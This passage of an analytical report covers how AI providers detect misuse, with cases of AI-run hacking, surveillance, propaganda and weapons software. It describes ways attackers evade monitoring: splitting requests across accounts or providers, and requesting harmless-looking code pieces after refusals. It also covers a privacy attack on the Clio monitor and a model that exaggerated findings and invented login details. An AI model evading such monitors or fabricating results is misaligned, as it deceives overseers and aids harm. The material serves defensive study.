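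Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns of a different bias in the cluster names, which tend to overstate harm because the naming instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Ordinary legal guidance may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice". This bias is tolerable in a search for misuse, where a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, but it makes the clusters a poor measure of how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. For counting, Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories. A provider could therefore use Clio to discover a type of misuse and then build a classifier to measure it.

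### What Clio found

In one case, Clio grouped conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were automated and working together to produce spam, and Anthropic banned them. Clio also revealed several accounts reselling access to Claude and a network that used one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play.

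The keyword network is the best evidence that grouping exchanges can reveal misuse that checking them one at a time would miss. But Tamkin and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and don't report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected surprises. After releasing its computer-use tool in October 2024, it examined a large sample of conversations in which Claude operated a computer. Before that year's US elections, it examined conversations about American politics. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibit.

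Clio can also reveal gaps in existing classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues compared the classifiers' flags on 500,000 conversations with a Claude model's ratings of how concerning each conversation was. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across clusters. But the classifiers often missed sexual content when a user asked to have it translated, and they wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures. The comparison can reveal known harms in unfamiliar forms, but not a harm that both the classifiers and the Claude model fail to recognise.

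Clio is now called Anthropic Insights, and outsiders have begun to use it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. None of the groups was studying misuse, but some clusters described it anyway, and Anthropic passes such clusters to its Safeguards team. Outsiders ask different questions than Anthropic's staff do, so their studies may reveal misuse that the company wasn't looking for.

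### Following one user over time

Hierarchical summarization examines each user more closely. A model first reduces every exchange, which may include long texts and screenshots, to a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words) about what the user wanted and what happened. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, which the model uses to write a report on the user's overall activity, citing typical exchanges and assigning a level of harm. People review the accounts with the most worrying reports.

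The instructions describe known harms but also tell the model to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. This led the system to flag attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which its instructions didn't mention. The approach only works for harms that a model can recognise without guidance, so a fraud in which every step looks like ordinary business could still get through.

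Anthropic staff judged 96% of the summaries of single exchanges accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Sumers and colleagues call the reports on whole users "highly reliable", but they don't publish an error rate for them or an estimate of how much misuse the system misses. The worst misuse the system found outside deliberate tests was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. People may have been doing little serious harm with computer use at the time, or the system may have missed it.

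An independent test was less encouraging. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks on a real computer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 90% of them. Other models, asked to judge from the agents' actions whether the agents were doing harm, were right 72% of the time on average. Hierarchical summarization improved this by at most 4%. The models in both studies are now old, so neither study is a good guide to how well current systems perform.

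### From a signal to a ban

Suspicious clusters and reports are only leads. Anthropic also gets leads from its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Outside leads are especially useful for novel misuse, because a victim or a security company may notice the damage even when the provider's logs look normal.

A reviewer first checks whether the lead is real. Only a few authorised staff may open the conversations behind a suspicious Clio cluster, and Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts based on clusters alone. For a hierarchical summary, the reviewer reads the report, then the exchanges it cites and a random sample of others. The random sample matters because the model selected the cited exchanges to support its conclusion.

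If the lead holds up, investigators work out what the person was doing and how. An inquiry can grow well beyond its starting point. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a fake think tank with a website full of copied academic work.

Investigators next try to establish who is responsible, which often requires evidence from outside the provider's logs. OpenAI (2025) linked a group of accounts used to develop malware to Russian-speaking criminals because the users had posted evidence of their work on Telegram. Technical skill also used to be a clue, since an elaborate attack suggested a well-funded group. But Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it no longer considers sophistication a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because AI can now give one person the abilities of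 a team.

The company then bans the accounts and uses what it has learned to change its classifiers, policies and products. Banned users may return, though. OpenAI has described a covert propaganda operation, probably Russian, that came back after an earlier ban. If investigators record the method as well as the account names, they are more likely to recognise the misuse when it returns under new names, instead of having to discover it again.

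### What 832 banned accounts reveal

A company can also study its past investigations together. Guru and colleagues did this in June 2026 with the 832 accounts they selected from a year of hacking-related bans. They chose accounts with enough detail to match the activity to ATT&CK techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. Selecting for detail may partly explain why 80% of the accounts involved misuse of Claude Code, since a coding agent can leave a detailed record of what it did.

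Guru and colleagues gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100. Writing malware was the most common activity (560 actors). Only 54 actors used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, but their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all actors. The highest-scoring actors were the most likely to use AI during a break-in as well as to prepare for one.

The share of actors rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

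Better detection could in principle account for the whole rise. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 200 higher-risk actors misuse a model in each half-year, and the provider always catches 10% of the low-risk group. If it catches 25% of the higher-risk group in the first half and 64% in the second, the results look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| | Low-risk actors caught | Higher-risk actors caught | Higher-risk share |
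|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| Second half | 100 | 128 | 56% |

In this example, misuse hasn't changed. The study does contain some evidence of a real change, because actors shifted from building tools towards work that usually follows a break-in. Attempts to list a victim's user accounts rose by 8.9%, for instance, while developing malware and other tools fell by 12%. But improved detection of break-ins could explain part of that shift. A provider that still has the older traffic could separate the two explanations by applying the same version of its detection system to samples from both periods.

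Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Skill is part of the risk score, so Guru and colleagues removed it from the score before comparing the two. Skill's correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an actor used was about as weak a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. A company that investigated its most skilled users first would therefore leave many of its most worrying cases until later.

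These correlations apply only to people Anthropic caught. If the most skilled attackers are better at hiding, the link between skill and risk could be stronger among all attackers.

### Why the score adds instead of multiplying

The risk score combines the threat an actor poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their factors, because an attack that lacks an essential ingredient will fail. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because they wanted to know which cases deserve attention, including cases where something is missing or unknown.

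The next table shows the difference for three imaginary cases, with each factor scored from 0 to 10.

| Case | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novice accidentally builds a program that spreads between machines | 0 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| A criminal has working malware but no known victim | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| A small-time spammer annoys some people | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 9 |

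Multiplying the scores ranks the spammer first and gives the other two a risk of zero, while adding them ranks the spammer last. Addition has an advantage for novel misuse because investigators often don't yet know what a user intends or whether anyone has been hurt. A zero in the table may only mean that they haven't found the evidence.

The disadvantage is that one high factor can raise the total even when little is happening. A known spy who used a model only to correct grammar would still score highly for threat. Guru and colleagues therefore describe the score as a measure of how concerning a case is, not a prediction that an attack will succeed.

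### A complete catalogue that missed the main danger

Every observed action fitted an ATT&CK category, but ATT&CK had no entry for the AI-run coordination that made the spying group so dangerous. The actions may all have fitted partly because the researchers were extracting techniques in order to match them to ATT&CK. Counting techniques would not have exposed the group either, since some low-risk actors used more.

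A list of the actions in an attack can look ordinary even when one person is attacking far more targets than before. To notice this change, investigators have to record how the actions fit together, for example how many steps the AI takes without a person, who chooses the next target, and how quickly one stage follows another.

Guru and colleagues are developing ways to detect when an AI takes many steps on its own and when it decides to change course during an attack. They are also discussing new categories with MITRE, which maintains ATT&CK. The method has spread quickly. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen it in every class of attacker it investigated, and free software now provides much of the structure that the spying group had to build. A company that waits for a shared catalogue to add a category may find that the method is already common by then.

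Other fields could have the same problem. A company that sorts fraud by type of message may not notice that one AI agent is now choosing the victims, writing to them and moving the money. It makes sense to leave space in every case record for what was unusual about the operation as a whole, and to compare those notes across cases from time to time.

### Misuse that providers can't see

Attackers can avoid detection by splitting their work across accounts. Hierarchical summarization usually combines the exchanges of one user, so ten accounts that each do a small part of a fraud may produce ten reports that look harmless. Clio can connect accounts, but only if their requests resemble one another, as they did in the keyword network. If a gang used one account for translation, another for programming and a third for product descriptions, its requests would probably end up in unrelated clusters.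 Investigators would need another link between the accounts, such as a shared payment card.

Threat actors who divide their work between different companies' AI tools are even harder to detect, and by October 2025 OpenAI was finding more of them. The returning propaganda operation, for example, used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video generator. OpenAI could see the prompts but not the videos, and the other company may have seen only a request for a short film. A single provider can't solve this by improving its own monitoring.

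Some of the work in misuse campaigns doesn't involve AI. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a front organisation that published a good deal of original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for a Russian operation. Even a complete record of the operators' chats would have shown only part of that campaign.

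Downloadable models, which leave no log with the developer, can also distort the misuse figures of companies that do keep logs. If strict monitoring drives criminals from a company's service to a downloadable model, the company will record less misuse even though victims suffer as much as before. Companies can learn about this misuse only from its effects, for example from victims, the police or security firms that recover malicious programs.

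### The privacy objection and the replies to it

To find unexpected misuse, a provider has to examine the conversations of users it has no reason to suspect, and many of these conversations contain things that users would not want a stranger to read. In a test on 5,000 Claude conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found that about 10% contained information that could identify a person or a small group. They also acknowledge that people might trust AI assistants less simply because a tool for examining conversations exists.

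Tamkin and colleagues reply mainly that automated summaries let a company learn about misuse while people read far fewer conversations. In the test, about 1.5% of the summaries still contained identifying information, and none of the cluster descriptions did. An AI model did the grading, but it had been 98% accurate on 1,237 examples with known answers. They add that they consulted civil-liberties experts, that Clio doesn't support analysis by location, and that publishing how it works lets outsiders criticise it.

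This reply is stronger for research than for misuse detection. In its user help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic promises that staff get no access to raw conversations when it uses Clio for research. In safety runs, staff need that access to investigate accounts, and these runs partly switch off the filters covered by the privacy test. Users' protection in these runs depends on limits on who may view conversations and for what purpose, and users have to trust Anthropic to enforce those limits.

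Before publishing the results of the 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the research version's cluster descriptions. They identified no users but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

In a different test, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, successfully attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using artificial medical conversations. They assumed the attacker could add conversations to the sample and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. When Clio was built with Qwen models, the attack revealed the target's illness in up to 65% of cases, and the answers it gave were almost always right. With Claude models, which Anthropic uses, it revealed the illness in 17% of cases. When the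 sample grew to 100,000 conversations, the attack on the Claude version worked in only 2% of cases, even though the attacker knew five symptoms.

But 2% is a serious failure for the people concerned. Clio's final safeguard, a model that checks cluster descriptions for private information, approved all 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted an illness.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It doesn't announce the period a study covers until afterwards, so attackers wouldn't know when to add their conversations, and few of those would get through random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that criminals already run large numbers of accounts. The Imperial College test doesn't settle this, because the testers used only published results and didn't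 add conversations.

Annamalai and colleagues favour a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single conversation can change the results much. They tested Urania, a system similar to Clio that uses it. With a fairly weak privacy setting, the attack's answers were right 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 100% for Clio. With a still weaker setting, they were right 58% to 100% of the time. The noise also makes Urania cover fewer topics. This could be acceptable in a study of how people use AI, but a search for new misuse may need to find the small, unusual groups that the noise hides.

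Another way to protect privacy is to choose the categories in advance. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use assigns conversations to preset labels and publishes only totals that combine at least 100 users. This makes a description less likely to reveal someone's secret, though Annamalai and colleagues think a determined attacker could still learn something from rare labels. But a system with preset labels has no label for a kind of misuse that its designers didn't think of.

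A provider can protect published research with noise or preset labels, and limit open-ended searches for misuse to a small team whose access outsiders audit. Even then, some traffic will go unsearched. Anthropic excludes certain trusted organisations from Clio because it has agreed not to retain their data. The agreement protects those customers' secrets, but Clio won't help Anthropic notice if someone steals one of their access keys.

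## Checking forecasts against the misuse that occurred

A team can score its forecasts against the real cases of misuse that monitoring finds. It needs copies of the forecasts from before each misuse began, because people easily convince themselves they expected whatever happened.

Each time the team revises the list, it saves a dated copy that records who might attempt each misuse, roughly how many cases the team expects, and which test or safeguard the entry led to. When a case arrives, someone who didn't write the list compares it with the last copy from before the misuse began and sorts it as expected, expected but misjudged in scale, or unexpected. An entry that led to no test or safeguard shouldn't count as a correct forecast. The team should also count the entries that never came true, because a list that avoids misses by including everything won't help anyone decide what to test.

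Suppose a team sorts 40 hypothetical cases and finds 22 expected, 12 expected but misjudged in scale, and six unexpected. The unexpected share is 15%, though with so few cases the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 7% to 29%. Uneven detection can cause a larger error, because a company usually has classifiers for the misuse it expected and so catches more of it. If the company catches half of the misuse it forecast and a tenth of the rest, the 34 forecast cases imply a total of 68, and the six unexpected cases imply a total of 60. The true unexpected share is then 47%. A low unexpected share among known cases can therefore reflect either good forecasting or poor detection of misuse the team didn't foresee.

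### What OpenAI expected from GPT-3

AI companies rarely publish their internal lists, but outsiders can try a rough version of this exercise with public records. In its 2022 account, OpenAI similarly distinguished misuse it hadn't anticipated from misuse it had anticipated but hadn't expected to be so common. It had prepared mainly for covert influence operations and for people using its coding model Codex to write malware. It then stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including the spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

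OpenAI's wording suggests that it underestimated such cases rather than missed them altogether, but an outsider can't check without its original risk assessments.

OpenAI also guarded against the wrong method for one misuse that was on its list. Earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, so the company limited how much text its model could produce at once. A pilot study showed that the limits had little effect on violations of its rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk.

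Later cases partly support this revised forecast. Anthropic found an operator in Kenya who had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50 and make them look like spontaneous opinions. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that people linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin, had generated batches of short comments for accounts on X and Telegram. But long articles remained common. An operation that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency published at least 8,913 of them on about 70 fake news sites.

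Neither short tweets nor longer articles were guaranteed an audience. The Kenyan tweets stayed within a circle of fake accounts and local influencers, and most of the articles drew little visible response. OpenAI saw some AI-written posts receive tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and it thinks much of the difference was due to the popularity of the posting account. A list entry for propaganda should therefore state how the material would reach people as well as what the model would write.

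### Three scenarios from 2018

Brundage and colleagues' forecast that AI would help attackers target people whose language they don't speak has held up well. In one scam that OpenAI describes, people probably in Cambodia posed as American lawyers and offered to recover money that victims had lost to earlier frauds. They used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their targets. In an espionage case that Anthropic reports, an operator aligned with the Chinese government, who knew no Arabic, used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria and to translate their replies during the conversations.

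*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also anticipated phishing emails tailored to each victim. In October 2025, OpenAI described a China-linked group that used ChatGPT to write polite emails from invented academics and conference organisers, adjusting the tone and adding references to particular institutions. The group was still researching how to automate the choice of targets, and OpenAI couldn't confirm whether it went ahead. By 2026, the Russian-speaking spy in Anthropic's report had AI agents that prepared and sent phishing emails and watched for successful break-ins. The forecast was right about the method, but it looked about five years ahead, so it may have predicted it too early, or investigators may have missed earlier cases.

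None of the six weapons cases in Anthropic's report matches the forecast of a bomb inside a cleaning robot. The closest case involves a group of developers in Russia, probably freelancers, who used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. They designed the drones to select targets, including people, and to order a detonation without human approval, and they tested the software in simulation and on real circuit boards. A generous scorer could call this a correct forecast of AI-guided bombs, but a strict one would call it a miss because guards who had learned to inspect cleaning robots would be no safer from a drone swarm. Before they see the cases, teams should decide how close a match has to be.

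Outsiders will also be able to check more recent forecasts against the misuse that occurs. *Preparing for Threats to Come* (Greenberg, 2025) introduced Google's annual security forecast for 2026, which the company based on trends it was already observing. This approach should work better for misuse that is already growing than for misuse that hasn't started.

### Is AI misuse new, or only faster?

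The companies that investigate misuse seem to disagree about how much has changed. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that had broken its rules. It repeatedly found people adding AI to their existing ways of working. In its hacking cases, it saw no new tactics and no sign that its models had given attackers novel offensive abilities. The China-linked phishing group, for example, mainly wanted to do its usual work a little more efficiently. When OpenAI's models refused to write openly malicious code for a group of Russian-speaking malware developers, the group requested harmless-looking pieces and probably assembled them elsewhere. The models helped with preparation but didn't carry out any of the attack.

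A month later, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which suspected state-sponsored spies had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. The company said that it had predicted such abilities would develop, but that the speed of their development stood out. Under the scoring rules above, this counts as a misuse that was expected but whose timing was misjudged.

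Some security researchers doubted the account. Dan Tentler, of the security company Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that attackers were unlikely to get such reliable work from models that often frustrate everyone else. Other sceptics compared the AI to hacking toolkits, which had automated parts of attacks for decades without making hackers far more capable. Critics also complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other defenders could use to check the story. Anthropic acknowledged in its account that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details, which gave the sceptics some support.

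Anthropic's September 2026 report goes some way towards meeting the complaint about evidence, because it lists technical traces for many of its cases. It also makes a broader claim. Anthropic writes that the spies' way of working has spread to every class of actor it investigated, and that in most of the hacking operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. Its examples include:

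- criminals who took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work
- a lone French-speaking activist who got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, most of them connected with European politics
- a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that targeted about 50 organisations and ran an automated search for software flaws that continued while its members were away.

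Yet Anthropic agrees with OpenAI about technique, writing that none of these operations depended on an entirely new method of attack. It says the economics have changed, because AI now does the labour that only well-resourced groups could once afford. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit from the results. In some of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so an operation with more autonomy isn't necessarily more harmful. The claim about "every class of actor" is weaker than it sounds, because a single case in each class would make it true, even if most criminals and spies still worked in the old way.

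The strongest evidence that AI does more than speed up attacks comes from the search for unknown flaws, called zero-days. One of the Chinese-speaking group's automated processes produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group confirmed several flaws in one security product in its own laboratory. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, a post by a member of Google's threat intelligence team, reports the team's first case of a criminal using a zero-day attack that the team believes AI helped to develop. Hackers have always looked for such flaws, but few people could find them, which limited the number of attacks. If AI removes that limit, zero-day attacks could do much more damage.

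Google's account of the speed of attacks is close to Anthropic's. According to the news site CyberInsider's summary of Google's September 2026 findings, a criminal took less than six hours to build and launch a system that stole thousands of login details from other organisations. The techniques were familiar, but Google's researchers thought the operation's speed and independence mattered. They had not seen anyone automate the whole process from discovering an unknown flaw to using it against a real victim. This fits Anthropic's case, where the group used separate automated processes to find flaws and to attack.

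By November, Google had found a server with software that analysed new security updates to identify the flaws they repaired, then tried to attack computers that didn't have the updates yet. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the server also held data stolen from victims, but that Google didn't disclose how many organisations the software had successfully attacked. Some attacks written by AI tools didn't work, and the tools often left traces that defenders could recognise. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said that attackers were mostly still exploiting known problems, but much faster and in greater numbers.

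Google nevertheless announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived," based on a threshold more modest than that phrase suggests. Google's "Stage 5" means that AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved (Mancini, 2026, The Hill).

Google's earlier reports are also a reason not to rely on headlines. In November 2025, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a "new operational phase" in which attackers no longer used AI just to be more productive. The February 2026 edition emphasised productivity gains again, the May 2026 edition described a transition to industrial-scale use, and the November 2026 edition announced another significant threshold. Each description may be accurate for the cases behind it, but together they don't form a consistent measure of change.

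Much of the disagreement between the companies therefore concerns what counts as novel. All three report mostly familiar techniques. They differ on how much of an attack the AI carries out, partly because OpenAI's statement is nearly a year older than Anthropic's latest report. Differences between the products may also contribute. Most of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had misused a coding agent, which can act on a computer, whereas OpenAI's October cases mainly involved people asking ChatGPT for text and code.

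### Surveillance, biology, fraud and weapons

Outside hacking, the 2026 reports describe several misuses with familiar goals but details that the safeguards handled badly. In surveillance, the main change Anthropic reports is that the work needs fewer people. One consultant used Claude to build a system for Mali's intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national phone networks. In China, an office that monitors religious groups used AI to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that had once occupied many teams. Nearly all the state-aligned operators targeted communities that their governments had persecuted for years.

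Anthropic had already listed surveillance as a potential misuse and prohibited it. When Iranian security units openly asked Claude to profile people, it refused, but it helped with many of their requests for surveillance software. Anthropic had anticipated the harm better than the form the requests would take, much as OpenAI had with long propaganda articles.

The biology cases are harder to classify. Anthropic describes five, involving working scientists who got around its regional restrictions, and doesn't claim that they intended harm. Without such intent, their work isn't misuse in the sense used here. In one case, researchers at a military institute asked for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request. In another, a researcher spent weeks on a project to study how bird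 flu adapts to mammals, but could use only Anthropic's weaker models, which the company judged to have given mainly clerical help. A third person used the more capable Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. The classifiers didn't block it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

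These cases show a gap in an earlier threat model. Anthropic writes that it designed the safeguards on its older models mostly to stop novices from recreating known weapons. The people in its report had training, institutional support and sometimes access to high-security laboratories. A company that tested its models only with beginners would not have prepared for these users. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of such use. The use itself may not be new, since nobody outside the companies can tell how long it has been going on.

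Fraud has changed less. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. A chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist, then workers using ChatGPT pressed the victims for larger and larger payments. OpenAI considered the combination of chatbot and human scammers unusual, but the scam followed a pattern much older than AI. OpenAI thinks the operation probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but the evidence comes mostly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI couldn't verify their figures.

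OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. That is encouraging, but the estimate compares only how often each happens, and one successful fraud can cost more than many correct warnings save.

Developing weapons software may count as a new goal. Anthropic says that since its November 2025 report it has identified new categories of threat actor, including people who use Claude to develop software for missiles, drones and other conventional weapons. One group in northern Yemen appears to have tested a guided rocket unsuccessfully and returned to Claude within hours to find out why it had failed. Anthropic's rules already banned weapons development, but it launched a new set of classifiers for explosives and weapons only recently, and its researchers developed new tests of abilities in these areas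 to accompany the September report. Anthropic arguably anticipated this misuse in its rules but only partly in its defences.

### What outsiders can check

All these conclusions depend on cases that companies chose to publish. Because Anthropic picked its most notable cases, its report can't show how common such operations are. Suppose a company investigates 1,000 actors and 20 of them use AI to run whole attacks. A report on ten of those 20 would read much the same if all 1,000 did.

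News coverage adds less confirmation than it seems to. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes the same six-hour case as CyberInsider and draws on the same Google report. The OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, is also based on Google's findings, and an AI wrote its summary. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* relies on Anthropic's own account of the hacking cases. Treating these as separate pieces of evidence would mean counting the same investigations several times.

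Some evidence comes from elsewhere. Microsoft published its own report in July 2026 on part of the Russian spy's campaign, in which the attackers reached hotel guests through the wireless network. The FBI issued a warning about the false lawyers, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator. These sources help confirm that the operations existed, but they reveal far less about how much the AI contributed, because only the provider has the conversations.

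The provider, in turn, often can't see what happened afterwards. OpenAI couldn't verify what the malware developers did outside ChatGPT, and Anthropic has to rely on public sources to learn whether propaganda reached an audience. Even a complete record of the chats wouldn't show what would have happened without AI. In one of OpenAI's cases, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The person's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead anyway. The wider effort had at least hundreds of staff and used other AI models, so the refusal may have made little difference.

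The companies also have interests that could affect how they describe their findings. OpenAI benefits if readers believe its models offer criminals nothing new. Anthropic has long warned about the dangers of powerful AI, and striking cases support its warnings. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents its warning alongside AI Threat Defense, one of the security products Google sells. None of this shows that a company has distorted its findings, but statements that go against a company's interest deserve extra weight. One example is Anthropic's admission that the cases it chose for their novelty involved no entirely new technique.

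Better evidence would require counts as well as descriptions of individual cases. A company could publish the number of cases in each category every quarter, using fixed definitions and stating how many accounts it examined, and let an outside auditor check a random sample. In 2022, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents. To test whether attacks have become faster, security firms could compare the time from break-in to theft in all their investigations before and after AI agents became common, a comparison that Anthropic's report does not include.

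### The best-supported kind of novelty

The cases can be sorted by goal, method and scale.

| Area | Goal | Method | Scale or staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Old | Old techniques, with AI coordinating several stages | One person attacks dozens of victims at once |
| Surveillance | Old | Mostly old | One consultant builds a national system |
| Propaganda | Old | Mostly old, though one group had AI impersonate a real activist in live chats | One account supplies about 70 fake news sites |
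| Fraud | Old | A chatbot hands victims to human scammers | Hundreds of targets at a time, by the scammers' own account |
| Weapons software | Old, but new among Anthropic's published cases | AI agents replace software engineers | Small teams run several projects |
| Theft of access to AI | New | Mostly old | One criminal attacks about 30 AI companies in four days |

The evidence best supports an increase in scale, including the use of old methods by fewer or less skilled people. This increase appears in nearly every area, and companies with different incentives and ways of choosing cases all report it. Some of Google's evidence comes from investigating break-ins on behalf of victims, so it doesn't depend entirely on records of what people asked a chatbot. The size of the increase is unknown because nobody has published a count with a reliable baseline.

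There is less evidence of new methods. The best example is AI-run coordination, which Anthropic and Google have both documented, but it consists largely of familiar actions carried out in faster succession. For a defender, whether existing defences can respond in time matters more than whether the method counts as new.

New goals have the weakest support. The clearest example is the theft of access to AI, which criminals use for their own attacks or resell. The person who attacked about 30 AI companies never got the unreleased Claude model they wanted, but Matthews reports that some victims of other thefts faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. Providers could hardly miss this misuse, since their customers receive the bills. Misuse with a new goal could go unreported for a long time if it left no such evidence and no classifier was designed to detect it.

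## Getting from a confirmed finding to a working fix

After investigators confirm a misuse, it continues until the provider has a working fix. Suppose that a new jailbreak leads to 40 successful misuses a day, and that the provider takes 10 days to detect it, 2 to triage it and 3 to fix it (all invented numbers):

40 × (10 + 2 + 3) = 600 successful misuses before the fix

Halving the time to detect would prevent 200 of these. Halving the time to fix would prevent 60, and halving triage only 40.

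Few fixes stop a misuse completely. If this one cuts successes fifteenfold, about 80 will still occur in the next 30 days, which is more than the provider would have prevented by working twice as fast. A weaker fix can still be worth releasing early. If engineers could finish one that cuts successes only tenfold in half the time, it would prevent 54 misuses before the better fix was ready, then let through about 1.3 more a day than the better fix would. Those extra misuses would take about 40 days to cancel out the early gain, so the provider should release the weaker fix and keep working on the better one.

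Now suppose that word of the jailbreak spreads. It leads to 5 misuses a day for the first three days, and the rate then doubles every three days, for a total of 465 misuses over 15 days. Halving the time to fix would prevent 120 of them, or 26%, compared with 10% at a constant rate.

### Triage

Staff first have to decide whether the problem is one person's behaviour or a weakness that anyone could use. Banning a lone fraudster may be enough, but a jailbreak that others can copy requires a change to the safeguards.

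OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company triages possible threats of violence. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained reviewers read it in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for closer investigation. In the most serious cases, investigators assess the risk against set criteria and decide whether to tell the police. Banned users can appeal.

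An automated flag takes seconds and a reviewer may settle a clear case in minutes, but a novel misuse can take days because no rule covers it. A provider can save some of that time by letting the investigator on duty suspend an account for a day or two without further approval. The downside is that strangers read some legitimate users' conversations and sometimes suspend their accounts by mistake.

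Reviewers quickly find out when they have wrongly banned a user, because the user complains at once. When they wrongly dismiss a dangerous user's case, they may see no sign of the mistake for months. Reviewers who learn mainly from complaints will therefore probably become too lenient. To correct for this, a second reviewer can re-examine a random sample of dismissed cases.

### Choosing a remedy

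The speeds in this table are rough estimates for a provider that has prepared each remedy in advance.

| Remedy | Speed after the decision | Cost to legitimate users | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban an account | Minutes | Severe for anyone banned by mistake, none for others | The same person or method returns under a new name |
| Block a known text pattern | Hours | Refusals of harmless text that happens to match | Reworded attacks succeed |
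| Retrain a classifier | About a day | More refusals of requests close to the forbidden subject | New variants succeed, or complaints rise |
| Restrict a feature | Minutes with a switch, weeks without one | Everyone loses some or all of the feature | The misuse moves to another feature |
| Retrain the model | Weeks | Possible loss of useful abilities | The old attack works again after a later update |
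| Withdraw the model | Minutes | Everyone loses the service | Attackers continue with another model |

A provider can combine a quick remedy with a slower, more accurate one. In the example, a crude text filter that stopped 80% of attacks from the day of the decision would prevent 96 misuses during the three days of work on the full fix. That is more than the provider would prevent by finishing the full fix in half the time.

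Small increases in the refusal rate can affect many people. If a provider handles 100 million legitimate requests a day and the new classifier refuses an extra 0.1% of them, it refuses 100,000 more requests a day to prevent about 37 misuses, or roughly 2,700 for each misuse prevented. That might be acceptable for preventing help with biological weapons but not for preventing spam.

OpenAI accepted a tradeoff of this kind when it restricted what ChatGPT says about violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises the company's 30 October announcement. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them, even when that information is elsewhere online. The limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so they also affect historians and journalists. OpenAI said the changes would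 begin to reach users within weeks.

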